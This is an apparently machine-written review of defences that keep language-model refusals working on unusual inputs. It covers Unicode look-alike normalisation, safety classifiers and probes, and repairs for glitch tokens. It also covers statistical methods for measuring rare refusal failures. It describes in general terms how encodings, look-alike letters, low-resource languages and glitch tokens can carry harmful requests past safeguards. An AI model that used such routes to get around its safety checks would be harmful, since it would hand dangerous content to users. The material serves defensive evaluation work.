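The Unicode normalisation forms NFKC and NFKD turn stylised mathematical letters into ordinary ones, but they also destroy information. They change 2⁵ into 25 and erase the difference between a bold letter that stands for a vector and a plain one that stands for a number.

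None of the four Unicode normalization forms merges the Latin and Cyrillic "o", because these are different letters. Merging them requires a separate map of look-alikes, and Unicode publishes lists that developers can use. Applying such a map to all text would garble ordinary Russian, so it is safer to change only words that mix alphabets. Deleting invisible characters can also damage text, since Persian spelling uses one of them and many emoji use another to join their parts.

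The map also has to be complete. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested software that detects fraudulent business emails. One detector caught 93% of fraudulent emails containing look-alikes when it had a full map, but 51% when the map was empty. A second detector, which relied on whole words, caught about 99% either way, so how much a map helps depends on the system that uses it.

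Developers can keep the original text alongside the normalised version. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both and raising an alert when normalisation has removed invisible characters. Normalisation doesn't help with code or ciphers, because their characters are already normal. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a low-compute filter that counts characters per token, because encoded text breaks into many short tokens. Such a filter could also flag ordinary Khmer or Burmese, which many tokenizers split into short pieces.

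### Classifiers trained on varied formats

Another defence is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Developers can train it on altered text without changing the main model. *AprielGuard* (2025) adds typing errors, character substitutions and paraphrases to its training data. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which covers Russian and English, includes 38,729 examples, both harmful and harmless, altered in eight ways, such as inserted symbols and phonetic spelling. Its developers also tested three changes that they had left out of training, but these were only lower case, upper case and informal rewording. Good results on such mild changes wouldn't show that HiveTraceGuard-Pro can handle a new encoding.

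Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed results for this approach. The researchers started from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. A language model used the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers then translated, paraphrased and reformatted. They trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the output as the model writes it. The output classifier can catch a harmful answer in plain language even if the request was encoded. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a private code with the model, so it can stop some encoded messages without decoding them.

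The system refused more than 95% of test attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page describes as not statistically significant, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The researchers had invited 405 people to attack an earlier version. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a method that worked on all ten target questions. That version refused far more harmless requests, so the two results describe different systems. Participants in a later public challenge found one such method, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

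The first output classifier didn't receive the user's request, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on a code set up in that request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the input. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it and passed only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. The table compares these systems with their version of the original pair. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

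| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large, and Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing required. The improvement in security is less certain. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they combined many kinds of attack, so they don't give a block rate for encoded text. Zhu and colleagues found that a determined attacker could still evade Anthropic's deployed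 classifiers.

### Gaps in the classifier itself

A classifier with its own tokenizer can fail on text that the main model processes correctly. In an example from outside safety, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, an older language model. The detector caught every unaltered sample but only 59% once look-alikes replaced 20% of the characters. A safety classifier with a similar weakness might let a harmful request through to a model that can still interpret it, much as glitch tokens may mislead moderation systems. *Unvalidated Trust* therefore recommends testing that the safety system's and main model's tokenizers handle unusual characters the same way.

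A probe avoids this mismatch because it uses the main model's activations, which come from the same tokens. It may detect harm in a request that the model has decoded, but if the model misreads a token, the probe receives the same faulty information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone, so their final system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

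## Repairing under-trained tokens

A safety classifier can catch a harmful request that the main model misreads, but it doesn't correct the misreading. Developers can instead address the cause by building a vocabulary with fewer bad tokens or by repairing the bad tokens in a finished model. Most repairs target glitch tokens, whether or not they are under-trained.

### Building a better vocabulary

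The simplest way to prevent under-trained tokens is to train the tokenizer on the same text as the model, as GPT-NeoX's developers did. Even then, a single source can add tokens that the model rarely needs. *From Where Words Come* (2026) trained a tokenizer on program code and counted how many code repositories each merge appeared in. Some under-trained tokens arose within the first 5,000 merges, including "PHPFHIR", which occurs in only one repository, and "chordie", from a repository of guitar tools. A developer could therefore require a pair to occur in several repositories before the tokenizer merges it.

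Counting repositories doesn't catch leftover fragments such as "verride" and "urrent", which occur in many projects as parts of longer words. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, remove fragments while the tokenizer is still learning. Each time it merges tokens x and y, they calculate

IoS(x) = f(x, y) / f(x),

where f(x, y) is the number of times the pair occurs and f(x) is the number of times x occurs anywhere. They do the same for y. Suppose "entucky" occurs 1,000 times, 960 of them after a "K". Its IoS is 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.9 the tokenizer adds "Kentucky" and drops "entucky". The freed entry goes to another token, which keeps the vocabulary at its planned size. Small translation models performed about as well with this tokenizer as with ordinary BPE, or slightly better. Many of the dropped tokens were ones likely to become under-trained.

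*Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) keeps the fragments in the tokenizer but hides them from the model. The tokenizer can still use a hidden fragment to build a longer word. If a hidden fragment remains after merging, the tokenizer splits it into visible pieces before passing the text to the model. Giving the freed vocabulary entries to more useful tokens shortened the tokenized text by about 0.3%. By comparison, adding 2,000 entries to an ordinary vocabulary shortened it by 1.5% to 3.8%.

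A new tokenizer normally requires a new model, but LiteToken removes fragments from existing ones. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, look for tokens with a low value of

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is how often the token appears in the final tokenized text and F₂ is how often the tokenizer absorbs it into a longer one. This ratio alone would also flag useful pieces such as "re", so they remove a token only if it also has few different neighbours. For example, " includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings, while "re" comes before many different pieces. By this standard, 4% to 10% of the English entries in six widely used tokenizers are fragments.

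LiteToken runs the original tokenizer, splits any fragments in the result, and then merges the pieces again without using fragments. For example, " democr" and "atically" become " democratic" and "ally". Misspellings often produce fragments, as when "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". When Sun and colleagues put errors like this into 10,000 questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and 0.82 points with LiteToken. On ordinary benchmarks, LiteToken lowered 27 of 30 scores, by about one point at most. Such a consistent pattern suggests a small but real loss, although Sun and colleagues describe performance as preserved.

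A developer could also block messages that contain known bad tokens. This works well for reserved tokens, which ordinary users have no reason to type, but blocking every glitch token would stop too many legitimate messages. Tang and colleagues found that an average of 7.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, contained a glitch token across the ten models they tested.

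### Deleting merge rules after training

An obvious way to repair a finished model is to delete the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the model receives smaller, more familiar pieces. In the GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues did this for every glitch token in two models, then retested both vocabularies.

| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch share before | Glitch share after |
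|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.7% (about 12,000) | 6.5% (about 14,200) | 11.9% | 12.7% |

Both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, so even though a seemingly small share of them broke, more tokens broke than were repaired.

Deleting the rule that creates a glitch token can damage normal tokens, because the tokenizer builds some of them out of glitch tokens. Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer, for example, builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". Deleting the rule that creates "rastructure" removes a rare failure on that fragment, but the tokenizer then splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens. The model had handled this common word correctly as one token, but it failed the tests on the split version.

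Tang and colleagues also tried deleting the rules for the glitch token's parts, and then the rules for the parts of those parts. The share of glitch tokens fixed went from 36.8% to 33.1% and then 37.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 40.7% to 44.2% and then 38.6% in Qwen3.8-27B. Using smaller pieces didn't consistently fix more glitch tokens, and the damage to normal tokens grew with every level.

### Repairs inside the model

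GlitchProber leaves the tokenizer alone and corrects the model's activations as it runs. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, found that glitch tokens disturb the later layers most, so in Llama-2-7B they correct layers 19 to 28 of 32. They first run a sample of normal tokens through the model and identify two groups of neurons in the MLP. One group is active for more than 99% of the sample, and the other is inactive for all of it. When the input contains a glitch token, GlitchProber changes the activation a of each neuron in these groups:

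a becomes a + β if the neuron is normally active,

a becomes a / α if the neuron is normally inactive.

The method calculates β and α from the average difference between normal and glitch tokens. With these values, it repaired an average of 50.1% of glitch tokens across five models, compared with 36.8% when Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed values for every model.

GlitchProber adjusts neurons that respond the same way to almost every normal token, and such neurons carry little information about which token is in the input. The method may therefore make a glitch token look more like ordinary text without restoring its spelling or meaning. It can also harm other abilities, and it lowered Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

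GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding before the model runs. The USENIX study by Tang and colleagues introduced it as a repair that needs no training. It mixes the embedding of a glitch token with those of nearby normal tokens. A simple mixture of this kind is

x′ = (1 − w) · x + w · n,

where x is the original embedding, n the average of the neighbours' embeddings and w a weight between 0 and 1. If x is (0.2, 0), n is (1, 2) and w is 0.5, the new embedding is (0.6, 1). In the ten-model comparison, the search covered weights in steps of 0.1 and between one and ten neighbours. It kept an edit only if the model then handled the token correctly, and otherwise restored the original.

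The edit moves the token to a well-trained region of the embedding space, but the neighbours of an under-trained token may have unrelated meanings, so the model might treat the token as something else with high confidence. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how likely the model is to output the token.

GlitchCleaner trains a small addition to the model. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, begin by setting aside special tokens and those that ordinary text can't produce, 229 of the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B. They ask the model to repeat each remaining token and collect the failures. They then add LoRA adapters to two of the MLP matrices in the later layers and train them on the failed tokens with the correct answers. A weight matrix W becomes

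W′ = W + λ · (s/r) · AB,

where A and B are the small trained matrices, r is their rank and s a scaling factor (both 4 here). The gate λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 if it doesn't. With the gate closed, the model is exactly the original one. With it open, the adapter affects the whole prompt, including all the normal words around the glitch token.

The gate matters because training all of a model's weights on glitch tokens can badly damage the model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 3,000 repetition exercises, and its MMLU score fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on their own exercises, the score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the loss depends heavily on how the training is done. With GlitchCleaner, the score was 46.2%.

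### Replacing the token with smaller ones

Companies usually test a model thoroughly before they deploy it, and any change to its weights or activations means repeating many of those tests. GlitchPatch therefore changes only the list of tokens that the model receives. A developer runs its slow stage once to build a table of replacements, and its fast stage applies the table to each request.

The slow stage starts by finding ways to spell the glitch token's text with normal tokens. These can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, including pieces that BPE never used to build the glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch fixed 87.5% of glitch tokens when it could use any normal tokens, and 73.8% when Tang and colleagues limited it to pieces from the merge history.

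A long token can have too many spellings to test them all, so GlitchPatch ranks them by estimated failure rate. It uses a few prompts to measure how often the model fails on each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces, then keeps the eight spellings with the lowest combined failure rates, with a small penalty for length. Without the pair measurements, the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B dropped to 81.7%. This fits the earlier finding that well-trained tokens can fail next to unfamiliar neighbours.

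GlitchPatch then tests the eight spellings with prompts that ask the model to repeat, spell or count the string. It discards any spelling that fails one of three check prompts and gives the rest a utility score:

U = F/m − κ · R/m₊ − λ · Δ/B.

Here m is the number of selection prompts (12), and m₊ is the number that the model passed with the original token. F is the number of earlier failures that the new spelling fixes, and R is the number of earlier passes that it breaks. Δ is the number of tokens the new spelling adds, and B is the most it may add (8). The weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02, so breaking an earlier pass is penalized far more than adding a token.

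Suppose the model passed 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. One spelling fixes 6 of the 8 failures but breaks one of the passes, and adds two tokens. Its utility is 6/12 − 2 · 1/4 − 0.02 · 2/8 = −0.005. A second spelling fixes 5 failures, breaks no passes, and adds three tokens. Its utility is 5/12 − 0.02 · 3/8 ≈ 0.41. GlitchPatch chooses the spelling with the highest utility, which must be above 0.05, so it chooses the second.

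Choosing the best of several spellings can reward luck, so the method uses different prompts at each stage.

| Stage | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 3 for each piece and each pair | Estimate failure rates and keep eight spellings |
| Check | 3 | Discard any spelling that fails one |
| Selection | 12 | Calculate the utility |
| Calibration | 4 | Confirm the winner, which must pass all four |
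| Final evaluation | the three GlitchQuiz tasks | Measure the published fix rate |

If the winning spelling fails calibration, GlitchPatch keeps the original token. It doesn't try the runner-up, because testing one spelling after another would turn calibration into a second round of selection. The selection and calibration prompts are worded differently, but all of them involve repeating, spelling or counting. Using separate prompts therefore protects against choosing a spelling that suits only one wording, but provides weaker evidence of whether the model understands the string.

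Each successful replacement becomes a rule in a table, which lists the number of the glitch token and the numbers of the tokens that replace it. When a request arrives, the ordinary tokenizer splits the text. GlitchPatch then looks up each token once, swaps those that have a rule and passes the result to the model. The text stays the same, byte for byte.

Simpler replacement rules do much worse. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with the parts in its merge history, which fixed between 35% and 45% of the tokens in three models. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length. Most of the benefit comes from testing spellings on the model to choose one for each token.

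### Results on ten models

Tang and colleagues applied all four repairs to the same ten models, with the same lists of glitch tokens. The models had about 1.6 million normal tokens in total. The build times are for eight A100 GPUs. The practical tasks are the questions, copying and code completion from the same study, tested on five of the models. Without repair, those five models got 45.2% of the tasks right.

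| Method | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken | Practical tasks | Mean build time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 46.8% | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 51.9% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 57.9% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 67.8% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.5% on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. Its delay figure assumes that one request in ten contains a token with a rule. Those requests took 0.3% to 0.7% more time in the three models that Tang and colleagues examined in detail, because the requests became slightly longer. The other methods broke at most about one in 2,000 normal tokens, so the differences in fix rate matter more in practice than the differences in damage.

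The benefit is smaller on the practical tasks than in the fix rates. A model that can spell a product's name may still lack information about the product, particularly if the name was rare in its training data, and replacing tokens cannot supply that information.

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because its replacement table contains only glitch tokens. A text without any of them reaches the model as the same token sequence and produces the same probabilities. GlitchPatch also runs after the tokenizer has finished merging, so "infrastructure" stays a single token, and the rule for "rastructure" applies only when that fragment appears by itself. Normal words could still be affected in a sentence where GlitchPatch replaces something, although tests on such sentences found almost no change.

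In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5%) have no possible replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell. GlitchPatch was more likely to fix tokens that had more spellings. It fixed 85.4% of those with one to three spellings and 98.7% of those with more than 50. For another 5.6% of the glitch tokens, the best spelling didn't improve the results enough to justify a rule. The tokens that can't be repaired probably include some of the least trained entries, such as byte values that users can't normally type.

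The table is valid only for the tokenizer and model version that the developer tested. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can turn a normal token into a glitch token or the reverse, and can change which spelling the model reads best. An old table would miss new failures, and might replace a token that the model has since learned with pieces it handles less well. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend rebuilding the table after every such change. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours.

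### Lower scores than in the original papers

GlitchProber's fix rate in this comparison is about half the 50.1% reported in its own paper, and GlitchCleaner's is 70.7%, compared with 86.9% in its own. Both original papers used older and mostly smaller models, which could explain part of the difference. But on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten models in this comparison, Fan and colleagues reported a fix rate of 95.1% for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues got 68.1%.

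A stricter test could also explain the difference, though two results count against this. Both original papers measured their main results with repetition alone, whereas Tang and colleagues required a repaired token to pass repetition, spelling and counting. When they looked only at tokens that had failed repetition, the averages were 22.9% for GlitchProber and 68.3% for GlitchCleaner, slightly lower than before. If a token counted as fixed in that analysis once the model could repeat it, the extra tasks can't be the cause. Fan and colleagues also found that GlitchCleaner repaired more than 90% of spelling and counting failures in Llama-2-7B when they trained it on those tasks.

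For GlitchCleaner, the most likely reason is that its training and test overlapped. Fan and colleagues trained the adapter on the glitch tokens they had found, using the same question they had used to find them, and they describe no tokens or wordings held back for the test. An adapter can do well on such a test by memorising the answers. Tang and colleagues tested with their own prompts, so the wording was probably new to the adapter. The list of tokens also differed, because Fan and colleagues left out tokens that hold only part of a character.

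Memorisation can't explain GlitchProber's drop, since its repair involves no training on answers. The repair depends on several settings that Zhang and colleagues adapted to each model, such as the layers to correct and the constants behind α and β. Another team may find worse settings, especially for models with a different number of layers. The speed measurements suggest that implementations vary widely. Fan and colleagues' version of GlitchProber made Llama-2-7B 82% slower, while Tang and colleagues report a delay of about 9%.

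The comparison also favors GlitchPatch because its pieces are all tokens that passed tests of repetition, spelling and counting, and it chooses among spellings using more questions of the same kinds. The practical tasks are a fairer test because they played no part in that choice. GlitchPatch still beat GlitchCleaner by 9.9 points on those tasks, so its advantage is probably real, though smaller than the 14.4-point gap in fix rates.

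### What the repairs can do for refusal

These repairs don't teach a model which requests to refuse. At best, the model responds to a request containing a repaired token as it would to an equally clear request in ordinary words. If it answers 5% of those ordinary requests harmfully, a perfect repair would not lower that rate. The lower unsafe-output rates after repair therefore suggest that the models had already learned to refuse many of these requests.

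Repairing a glitch token could also make some requests more dangerous, because the model would read them better. If the token names the dangerous thing itself, an unrepaired model may misread it and give a useless answer. After the repair, only safety training would prevent a harmful answer. The safety test of the four repairs is weak evidence about this case because it used randomly chosen tokens, few of which would have been the key word in a request.

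Another weakness of GlitchCleaner is that Fan and colleagues trained its adapter only on harmless exercises in which the right response was always to comply. The adapter switches on whenever a prompt contains a glitch token, so it could make the model more compliant on those prompts. That might be why GlitchCleaner left more unsafe replies than GlitchEdit despite fixing more tokens. A developer could test this by adding refusals of harmful requests to the adapter's training data.

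With GlitchPatch, a developer's earlier tests of a model's refusals remain valid for every request that contains no token in the table, because the model receives the same input as before. After changing the embeddings in a tied model, the developer would have to run the tests again.

A company that screens requests with a separate classifier would need to repair the classifier too, using a table built for it. If the company repaired only the main model, that model might correctly interpret more requests that the classifier still misinterprets.

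These methods don't address most of the other rare inputs, because a table of glitch tokens doesn't change how a model handles the well-trained tokens in a Somali request or a message in code. Training on varied segmentations might help a model read the unusual splits that GlitchPatch produces, but refusing harmful requests in a new language or format still depends on whether safety training carries over.

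## Measuring how far refusals generalise

A refusal rate is an average over whichever requests the tester chose. If shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the harmful requests come from different groups of inputs, and the model refuses shares r₁, r₂ and so on of those groups, the overall rate is

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

Each r depends on the model, but the tester chooses each w. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They would refuse 85.7% of requests in a test with 95% of its requests in high-resource languages, but 65.9% in a test split evenly between the two groups.

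A developer could average refusal rates across kinds of input, weighting each kind by its share of real traffic. This gives a good estimate of how often failures happen in ordinary use. But a format that makes up one request in 10,000 can lower that average by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the model never refuses anything written in it, and someone who wants a harmful answer can use that format every time. To show coverage, a test therefore needs a separate result for each kind of input.

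### Dividing the inputs into groups

Inputs can differ from plain English in token frequency, segmentation, language and format. A tester might choose three levels of token frequency (common, rare and under-trained), three segmentations (canonical, random and single characters), ten languages and four formats (plain text, code, an encoding and look-alike letters). Testing every combination would require 360 groups of requests. With 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in each group, the model would produce 216,000 replies.

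Changing one feature at a time from plain English reduces the test to 17 groups and 10,200 replies. This smaller test can miss features that cause harm only in combination. For example, random splits barely affected Qwen3-8B in English but clearly hurt its performance in Hungarian, so a few combinations are worth adding.

Each group should contain the same harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. For rare tokens, the tester needs four versions of each request: with nothing added, with an ordinary word added, with the rare token added, and with the same string added but spelled in well-trained tokens. The GlitchPatch safety test had only the last two.

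Using the same requests also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model refuses 270 of 300 harmful requests in plain form and 246 in an altered form, a drop of 8 percentage points. If the two groups contained different requests, the standard error of that drop would be about 2.8 points. With the same n requests in both, of which b lose their refusal and c gain one, the standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

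If b is 30 and c is 6, this is about 1.9 points. A test with different requests would need about twice as many requests to be equally precise.

The tester also has to check that the model can read each form, for example by asking it to restate the harmless requests. Harmful requests work less well here because a model may refuse to restate them.

Each group's score is its refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

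The table shows invented results for five groups.

| Group | Requests understood | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 99% | 95% | 4% | 91 points |
| Under-trained token added | 94% | 88% | 6% | 82 points |
| Low-resource language | 80% | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Look-alike letters | 90% | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| Encoding | 3% | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

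The average refusal rate on harmful requests is 68.8%, but this describes no group well. The encoding has the smallest difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, but the model can hardly read it, so the result is weak evidence about safety training. Among the groups the model can read, look-alike letters have the smallest difference, even though the model refuses more harmful requests there than in any other group. The low-resource language is more dangerous than look-alike letters because the model refuses fewer than half of the harmful requests in it. A report should therefore name the group with the smallest difference and also show both refusal rates and the unsafe-output rate for every group.

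Chance affects which group comes out worst. If a model's true refusal rate is 90% in each of 20 groups, and the tester tries 100 harmful requests per group, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 84%. The tester should retest the worst group with new requests before treating it as a real weakness.

### What a sample can rule out

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

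p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%. A model that failed that often would give about 3,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Dividing the trials among groups weakens the conclusion about each group. If the 1,000 trials cover 20 groups equally, each group gets 50, and seeing no failures in 50 trials is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%.

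The limit also applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Tang and colleagues flagged 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and drew tokens at random for 1,000 harmful requests, which could cover at most 3.4% of the flagged tokens. If 30 of those tokens were much more dangerous than the rest, 1,000 random draws would miss all 30 about 36% of the time.

The list of flagged tokens is finite, so it's possible to test all of them instead of a random sample. Testing each one with one harmful and one harmless request would take 58,902 replies. Finding the tokens took about 745,000 replies, from three tasks on each of 248,320 vocabulary entries, so the safety test would add only 8%. But a token might weaken the refusal of only a few harmful requests, so testing just one could miss the effect. Trying every token with each of 1,000 harmful requests would take more than 29 million replies.

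### Average and worst-case figures

Someone trying to get a harmful answer can make several attempts. Suppose that each of k versions of a request contains a different glitch token, and that each version independently has a 23.4% chance of producing an unsafe reply, the average rate in the GlitchPatch test. The chance that at least one version succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.234)ᵏ = 1 − 0.766ᵏ.

This is an illustration, not a measured result. The formula treats all requests as equally easy to get answered, which is unlikely. The table compares it with two other cases that have the same average failure rate. In one, 30% of requests are close decisions that fail 78% of the time, and the rest never fail. In the other, 23.4% of requests always fail and the rest never do.

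| Versions tried | All requests equally easy | 30% are close decisions | 23.4% always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 30.0% | 23.4% |
| 12 | 95.9% | 30.0% | 23.4% |

A test that tries one token per request cannot show whether the share of requests with an unsafe reply after 12 attempts would be 96% or 23%. If some requests get unsafe replies more easily than others, the true share is lower than the formula gives, even if the attempts on each request are independent.

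Failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems and counted three models' mistakes. In three cases, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures on a problem. One model, for instance, repeatedly failed when a fraction in the problem was 2/7. Arithmetic is a different task from refusal, but a model's refusals could also fail on particular subjects or tokens.

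Clustering can also help an attacker. If a few tokens weaken the refusal of almost every request, someone who has found one of them needs only one attempt per request. A tester could look for both patterns by trying the same 12 tokens with each of 1,000 requests, then counting failures by request and by token. That would take 12,000 replies, plus another 12,000 for matched harmless requests.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

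Direct testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs of the model.

Some failures are rare because a model picks its words partly at random and only occasionally picks ones that lead to a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. They compared each model's most likely reply with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to the same request.

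| Model | Requests answered harmfully in the most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply to about 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made fewer errors than that. If the judge's error rate was the same for every model, false alarms can explain at most about 18 points of each result, so most of the increase in the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

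To avoid generating 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's activations to make a less safe copy, sample replies from the copy, and correct for how much more likely it was to write them. If P(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model, Q(x) its probability under the copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

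p̂ = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · P(x)/Q(x), summed over the k replies.

Suppose the copy gives harmful replies half the time, and each one is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful replies. In the researchers' tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

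In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A tester who compares a plain request with an altered one should therefore use several wordings of both, or an effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

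Other methods predict the riskiest request in a large set from a small one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful output, then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

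−log Q(n) = C · n^(−α),

where C and α are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would produce a harmful output about 1.7% of the time, even though the test found nothing above 0.01%.

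Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests in the sample was too low 72% of the time. Some of their forecasts were far off, which raised the average error on a logarithmic scale to the equivalent of a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words.

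The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. A forecast made from English prompts therefore can't be relied on for requests written in Khmer or in an encoding. A tester would need to make a separate forecast for each language or encoding.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a problem closer to that of rare tokens, where the model always gives its most likely output and only the input varies. It tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a transformer with one to four layers output a particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running the model more than four billion times per type of input. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000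 runs.

Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the output, gave the best estimates. The other method fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolates to values that never occurred in the sample. It did worse, but it does not need to find any failing inputs, which could be an advantage if only a few obscure tokens cause failures. Neither method is ready to test refusals yet, because Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently and looked at only one output token.

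*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on similar small models, reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tends to overestimate their probability. Parulekar and Liu's method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but the extrapolation method could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. For refusals of very dangerous requests, a developer might reasonably prefer the estimate that errs on the high side.

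Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare output by splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones. It works on the model's internal activations, so it doesn't have to search for an input that produces the output. If one in ten sets of activations reaches the first level of risk, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth is 1 in 10,000. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short and generates variations of the rest. These variations follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit makes the estimate less accurate.

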